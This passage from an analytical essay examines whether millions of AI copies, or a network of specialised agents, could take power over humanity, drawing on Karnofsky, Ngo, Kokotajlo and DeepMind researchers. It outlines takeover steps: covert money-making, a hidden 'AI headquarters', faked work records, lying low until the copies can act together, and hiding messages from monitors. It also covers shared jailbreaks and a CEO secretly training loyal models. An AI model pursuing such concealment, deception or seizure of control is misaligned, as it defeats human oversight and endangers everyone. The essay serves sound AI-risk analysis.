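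The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's post, replies that the dispute may matter less than it seems, because AI is improving very quickly even without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute already grows about tenfold a year, which would be 10 billion-fold over a decade if the trend lasted. But part of that growth comes from spending 2.5 times as much on hardware each year. Spending is already close to 1% of the world's output, so at that rate it would exceed today's entire output within about six years. Without a stronger feedback loop, growth in the number of copies would have to slow well before then.

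## Would such a collective have power over humanity?

Copies of an AI system could do more work than everyone alive and still have no power over anyone, just as accountants can understand a company's finances better than its owner does without controlling the money. The copies would have power over humanity only if they, or the people who command them, could get their way even when everyone else resisted. Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the copies could do this even if none of them was cleverer than a skilled person.

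### How human-level copies might win

Bostrom had imagined a system with what he called cognitive superpowers, which could develop overwhelming weapons or manipulate people far better than anyone can now. Karnofsky leaves these out. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building human-level AI systems that cooperate to overthrow them, and that each copy can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. By defeat he means that the copies could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He expects events to go roughly like this:

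1. The developer runs as many copies as its hardware allows, which he puts at several hundred million.
2. The copies earn money, for example by trading on financial markets, and the money pays for more hardware. They also find ways to run more copies on the same chips.
3. Companies and armies put copies to work everywhere because it pays. Some copies operate robots, vehicles and drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together.
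4. The copies obtain an "AI headquarters", where they can run servers and factories that people can't shut down.
5. From there they develop weapons, build military equipment and break into computer systems until they can overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky suggests several ways the copies could get a headquarters. They could use persuasion, money or threats to get people to buy property and rent servers for them, so the authorities would see only a business with human owners. They could also break into the servers they already run on and fake the records to make it look as if they were doing their jobs. If they operated enough military equipment, they could defend territory or offer some government a deal. Once the headquarters had weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

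Some people doubt that software without a body could have power over humanity. In response, Karnofsky asks us to imagine highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would be worried. This is a fair answer to the objection about bodies, but he assumes that the AIs would be that numerous and would share a purpose.

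The estimated number of copies is probably too high for the start. If the first human-level system resembles today's language models, the hardware that trained it could run perhaps one to five million copies, which is closer to the size of the US armed forces than to the human population. The copies could still buy hardware to run more copies, but factories would have to make it, which would give people more time to notice.

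Karnofsky doesn't think people would be safe if they deliberately ran only a few copies. The world would then be full of computers that could run many more, which he describes in Carl Shulman's words as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One copy that broke into a few servers could recruit people, earn money and rent more servers, and to an outsider this might look like an ordinary trading firm.

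### Does AI have to become a civilisation first?

People needed a civilisation to dominate the planet, and building one took them thousands of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that AI would need one too and that we would see it coming. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that solving it fast and in bulk follows soon after. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics, for example, needed the most expensive machines for only a few years.

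They think a company creates a small civilisation's worth of minds as soon as it releases a model and starts enough copies to meet demand. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, which they compare to a small nation. They therefore expect that soon after AI systems become capable enough for a million of them to take over, a million will be running.

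That is plausible as arithmetic. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate 200,000 instances would become a million in about 14 months. But these instances work on separate requests from separate customers, so a million of them answering emails would not be a nation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets don't all work in harmony.

They also argue that AI could build more advanced equipment using our computers, our factories and the laboratories that already make DNA to order, instead of building its own industry from nothing. This would be a shorter path than the one people took, although the copies would still have to gain control of the factories.

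Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the comparison between copies and people, because they expect a single system to become far more capable than any person. The period in which copies are dangerous only because of their number might therefore be short. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay that disputes the central claim of their book, agrees. Developers with human-level copies would probably try to build faster and smarter minds rather than wait years for the copies' discoveries, and those minds would probably also be more unified and more dangerous.

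### What could hold the copies back?

A sudden workforce of hundreds of millions of AI copies would be hard to use. If a bank with 1,000 traders got a million more overnight, its managers would have to decide what each should do and stop them from bidding against one another. The bank's profits would not rise a thousandfold, because much of what a trader earns comes from other people's mistakes. Copies that design medicines would still need trials, approval, factories and buyers. By the time the first products were on sale, rival companies might have human-level systems of their own.

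Some of this difficulty would be temporary, because companies will have had years of practice with weaker systems and copies can manage other copies. More importantly, copies can seize power without being useful in every industry. Breaking into computers and persuading people to help would matter most, and neither requires a factory. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the copies would quickly dominate the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could do serious harm.

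Rivalry between countries might help the AI systems. A government that feared losing the race to human-level AI could move the research to guarded sites with their own power supply, built to survive an attack. It would then have built something very like the headquarters Karnofsky describes.

People could also switch the copies off, since data centres are large and their owners know where they are. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project.

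Karnofsky replies that a huge population could hide in a small space, perhaps underground. That is doubtful on today's hardware, because at about 75 watts per digital worker, 100 million would need 7.5 gigawatts, roughly four times what all of OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025. A smaller group could hide more easily. If 1% of the AI chips in use then had been outside the large data centres, they could have supported about 2.4 million digital workers, on Epoch's central estimate.

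The greater danger seems to be that the copies would hide by appearing to work normally, so that nobody had a reason to turn them off. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on them, shutting them all down would do so much damage that governments might delay until it was too late. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together.

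People would have AI systems on their side too. The plan Kokotajlo describes to 80,000 Hours relies partly on independently trained systems that would monitor each other for signs of trouble. Copies of the same model may be poor monitors. Some of the OpenAI agents in the attack on Hugging Face expressed doubts but rarely acted on them, and Avalon-M1's agents became less likely to alert people as training went on. Even reliable monitors wouldn't make the two sides equal in every field. Kokotajlo thinks attackers may have the advantage with biological weapons, so a defender with as many copies could still lose.

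Finally, greater ability would not by itself give the collective authority over people. The baker's agent may understand her accounts better than she does, but the bank needs her signature to lend money. Even people who seize a government by force need others to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, which could function well only if many other parts of society cooperated. Civil servants, soldiers and workers can therefore make a country ungovernable by refusing to cooperate.

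Davidson adds that very powerful AI could replace those people. Their refusal would then hinder a new ruler much less, whether that ruler was a person or a group of copies. Authority can also pass to AI systems without a coup. If a manager approves everything her AI agents recommend, she keeps her title, but the agents make the decisions. Something similar may have begun at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people now review a smaller share of code changes.

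### Would the copies act as one?

Many companies and governments will own human-level AI, and each will give its copies different jobs. Karnofsky considers the objection that this would create a balance of power. He replies that the balance wouldn't help if AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them, because the outcome would then depend on how the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. He is right, but it is uncertain whether AI systems would cooperate in this way.

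Copies with the same weights can have different aims. Suppose one copy negotiates for a bakery and another for its flour supplier, and both have learned to get the best price for their client. One tries to lower the price of flour and the other tries to raise it, because they have different clients. If training had instead given the model a goal that didn't depend on its client, such as making one particular company as large as possible, every copy would have that same goal.

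In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that a badly trained system might care only about its score on its current task, or it might have long-term goals of its own, which he finds much scarier. A copy that only wants a good score on a bookkeeping task gains nothing by helping another system in a different data centre take over the world.

If copies did share a long-term goal, they would have advantages that human conspirators lack. A copy could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place. Developers also increasingly train models to work in groups. Karnofsky suggests the copies could open email accounts and write to one another. Copies with different goals might still form an alliance if each expected to gain, as people do.

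There are also reasons to expect conflict among the copies. An alliance against humanity would have to decide who got what afterwards, and its members would need to trust one another in the meantime. Avalon-M1's identical agents relied on one another less and less as training continued, even when that was the only way to earn a larger reward. Copies would also compete for the help of the same few people with access to money, servers or weapons.

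A flaw that all the copies share could do harm even if the copies had no common aim. For example, someone might discover a sentence that makes the model pay, without checking, any invoice that contains it. If thousands of firms received such invoices on the same day, every bookkeeping copy that read one would pay it. Researchers call text that makes a model ignore its rules a *jailbreak*.

Shared flaws also limit how much safety a company can get by having copies check one another. Suppose three copies review each proposed action, and each misses 1% of harmful ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one harmful action in a million. But if a shared flaw makes every copy miss one harmful action in 1,000, at least that fraction will get through, however many copies review them.

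### Is a collective safer than a single system?

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compared a group of AI systems with a single system that could do the same amount of high-level work, such as research or strategic planning. He found arguments on both sides:

- **Understanding it.** Members of a group have to send each other messages, which people may be able to read. The parts of a single system can develop private ways of communicating.
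- **Changing its structure.** A group can reorganise itself much more easily than a single mind can rearrange its own parts. This makes the group more adaptable, but also means that it could improve itself.
- **Retraining it.** Developers can train a single system on a new goal in the same way as before. In a group, it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. A member that is still learning a skill may also disturb the others, and the lower reward then teaches it to stop trying.
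- **Pursuing goals.** A group whose members want different things may pursue any one goal less single-mindedly. But competition between the members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

Ngo concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members. If developers used the same kind of training in both cases, he thought it was unclear which was preferable.

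A reader, Donald Hobson, questioned whether people could follow the messages. Ngo had suggested limiting how much the members could send, but Hobson pointed out that they would then compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like random noise to anyone without the key.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, asked in the comments on *AGIs as collectives* what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo said the main arguments that AGI is dangerous depend on properties such as strong goals, a desire to improve itself and workings that people can't understand. The arguments apply less to a system with less of these properties, so he considers it safer.

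Dai disagreed. He thought AGI could go wrong in many independent ways, so weakening one dangerous property would still leave many risks. He also thought that perhaps only a few very specific designs were both safe and possible to build, and that some of these might pursue goals quite strongly. He worried, too, about futures in which humanity survives but good values guide only a small part of what happens.

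Ngo replied that hardly anyone had examined most of these thirty or so dangers closely, and that someone who proposes a new way for the world to end bears the burden of proof. Dai answered that civilisation's ability to harm itself has grown with its power, so he was only extending a trend. They didn't resolve this disagreement, which matters for the argument about copies. Conflicting goals among a collective's members would help if Ngo is right, but may only change how things go wrong if Dai is right.

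*The IABIED statement is not literally true* gives a more optimistic example. It disputes the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The essay describes making billions of digital copies of a sensible, kind friend and running them at 100 times human speed. Together they would soon surpass humanity in science, business and war, but they probably wouldn't kill everyone. If developers could make an AI system about as capable and decent as that friend, its copies would together be a superintelligence that people could survive.

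He suggests some precautions. No copy would run for more than 20 years of its own time, which at that speed is 73 days. Most would be less than a year old in their own time, and so still close to the original. A young copy would watch over every older one. The copies would also use slightly different filters on what they read, so that one jailbreak would be less likely to affect them all.

Running a billion copies that fast would take at least 50 times the computing power of all the AI chips likely to be in use at the end of 2027, so nobody could test this soon. More basically, good behaviour in one copy may not carry over to a society of them. One commenter pointed out that the copies might themselves build a more powerful and dangerous system, as people seem likely to do now. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* accepts that relying on this plan would be deeply irresponsible, and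 disputes only the claim that it is more than 90% likely to end in disaster.

### What if no single agent is generally capable?

So far the argument has started with one human-level system that somebody copies. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider another possibility, *patchwork AGI*, in which general ability first appears in a network of agents with different skills, none of which could do every kind of work alone.

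Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a financial report as an example. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third runs the calculations, while a lead agent divides the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. If agents could find and hire one another for enough kinds of task, the network might eventually be able to do anything people routinely do.

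Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favour networks of specialised agents, since a specialised model is often good enough and cheaper than the most powerful one. Common standards that let agents from different companies exchange messages would speed up this shift. People might also take part, doing narrow jobs or physical tasks for the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

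This makes the warning signs harder to recognise. A company can test a single new model before releasing it, but a patchwork might have no clear starting point and no owner responsible for the whole. It could grow gradually, or a better program for dividing up tasks could suddenly make existing agents much more capable as a group. The researchers therefore propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

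A varied network should have fewer shared flaws than a million copies of one model, and probably less common purpose. But agents could still collude, and it is hard to assign blame for harm that results from many small contributions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would also separate these markets from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check an agent's payments or code before they took effect outside. That would give people much more control, but checking is slow, and a firm that skipped it would have an advantage.

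### When the copies obey their owners

If developers solve all these problems and copies do exactly what their owners want, somebody will command millions of capable workers who never refuse an order. In his exchange with Dai, Ngo wrote that if all the AGIs served the same person, that would amount to making the person a dictator, though he thought it would be hard to get others to agree to it.

In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expected one to five companies to own the leading AI systems. Each company would have one to three systems, with a million copies of each. If the systems were superintelligent, he thinks about ten minds would decide almost everything, counting all the copies of a system as one mind. Nobody can yet reliably choose what values those minds have. If researchers learn how to, he expects the heads of the companies to choose, so between one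 and 100 people would make the decision.

Dictators have always depended on their people to fight in their armies and work in their factories. Kokotajlo argues that whoever controls all the AI systems won't need anyone else. Davidson makes the same point about coups. The argument applies even if the copies are only as capable as people, provided there are enough copies and enough robots. There are too few robots today for copies to replace most soldiers or factory workers, which gives ordinary people some protection.

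AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a company head uses AI to seize control. The scenario assumes that developers can give a system the goals they intend, but that others can't reliably check what those goals are. Copying makes this combination especially dangerous, because someone who secretly trained a model to be loyal to him would have loyal copies everywhere it was in use, perhaps including the government offices that were supposed to supervise him.

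Members of the group put the chance of a company head becoming dictator this way at between 2% and 20% if AI systems don't take over themselves, and higher if they include small groups of conspirators. These are personal guesses. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that slightly biased news and slight sabotage of opponents would be enough. The reader partly withdrew the objection after learning that the system in the scenario is vastly better at politics than any person, but kept it for weaker systems, so it still counts against a takeover by this method with copies that are only as capable as humans.

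Kokotajlo has changed his proposed remedies somewhat. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he thought a few giant systems were hard to avoid, and wanted everyone to have a vote on the values those systems follow. Each person might also have an AI representative to negotiate for them, so that a majority couldn't simply sacrifice the rest. By July 2026, his group was proposing a deal between the United States and China that would slow AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, and let developers in several countries catch up with the leaders.

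Having more owners would help less if they all used the same model, because one hidden loyalty or flaw could affect them all. Publishing the training methods should make such loyalties harder to hide, but it would also spread knowledge of how to build powerful systems. That is one reason the plan limits how fast anyone may advance. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and he estimates a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.
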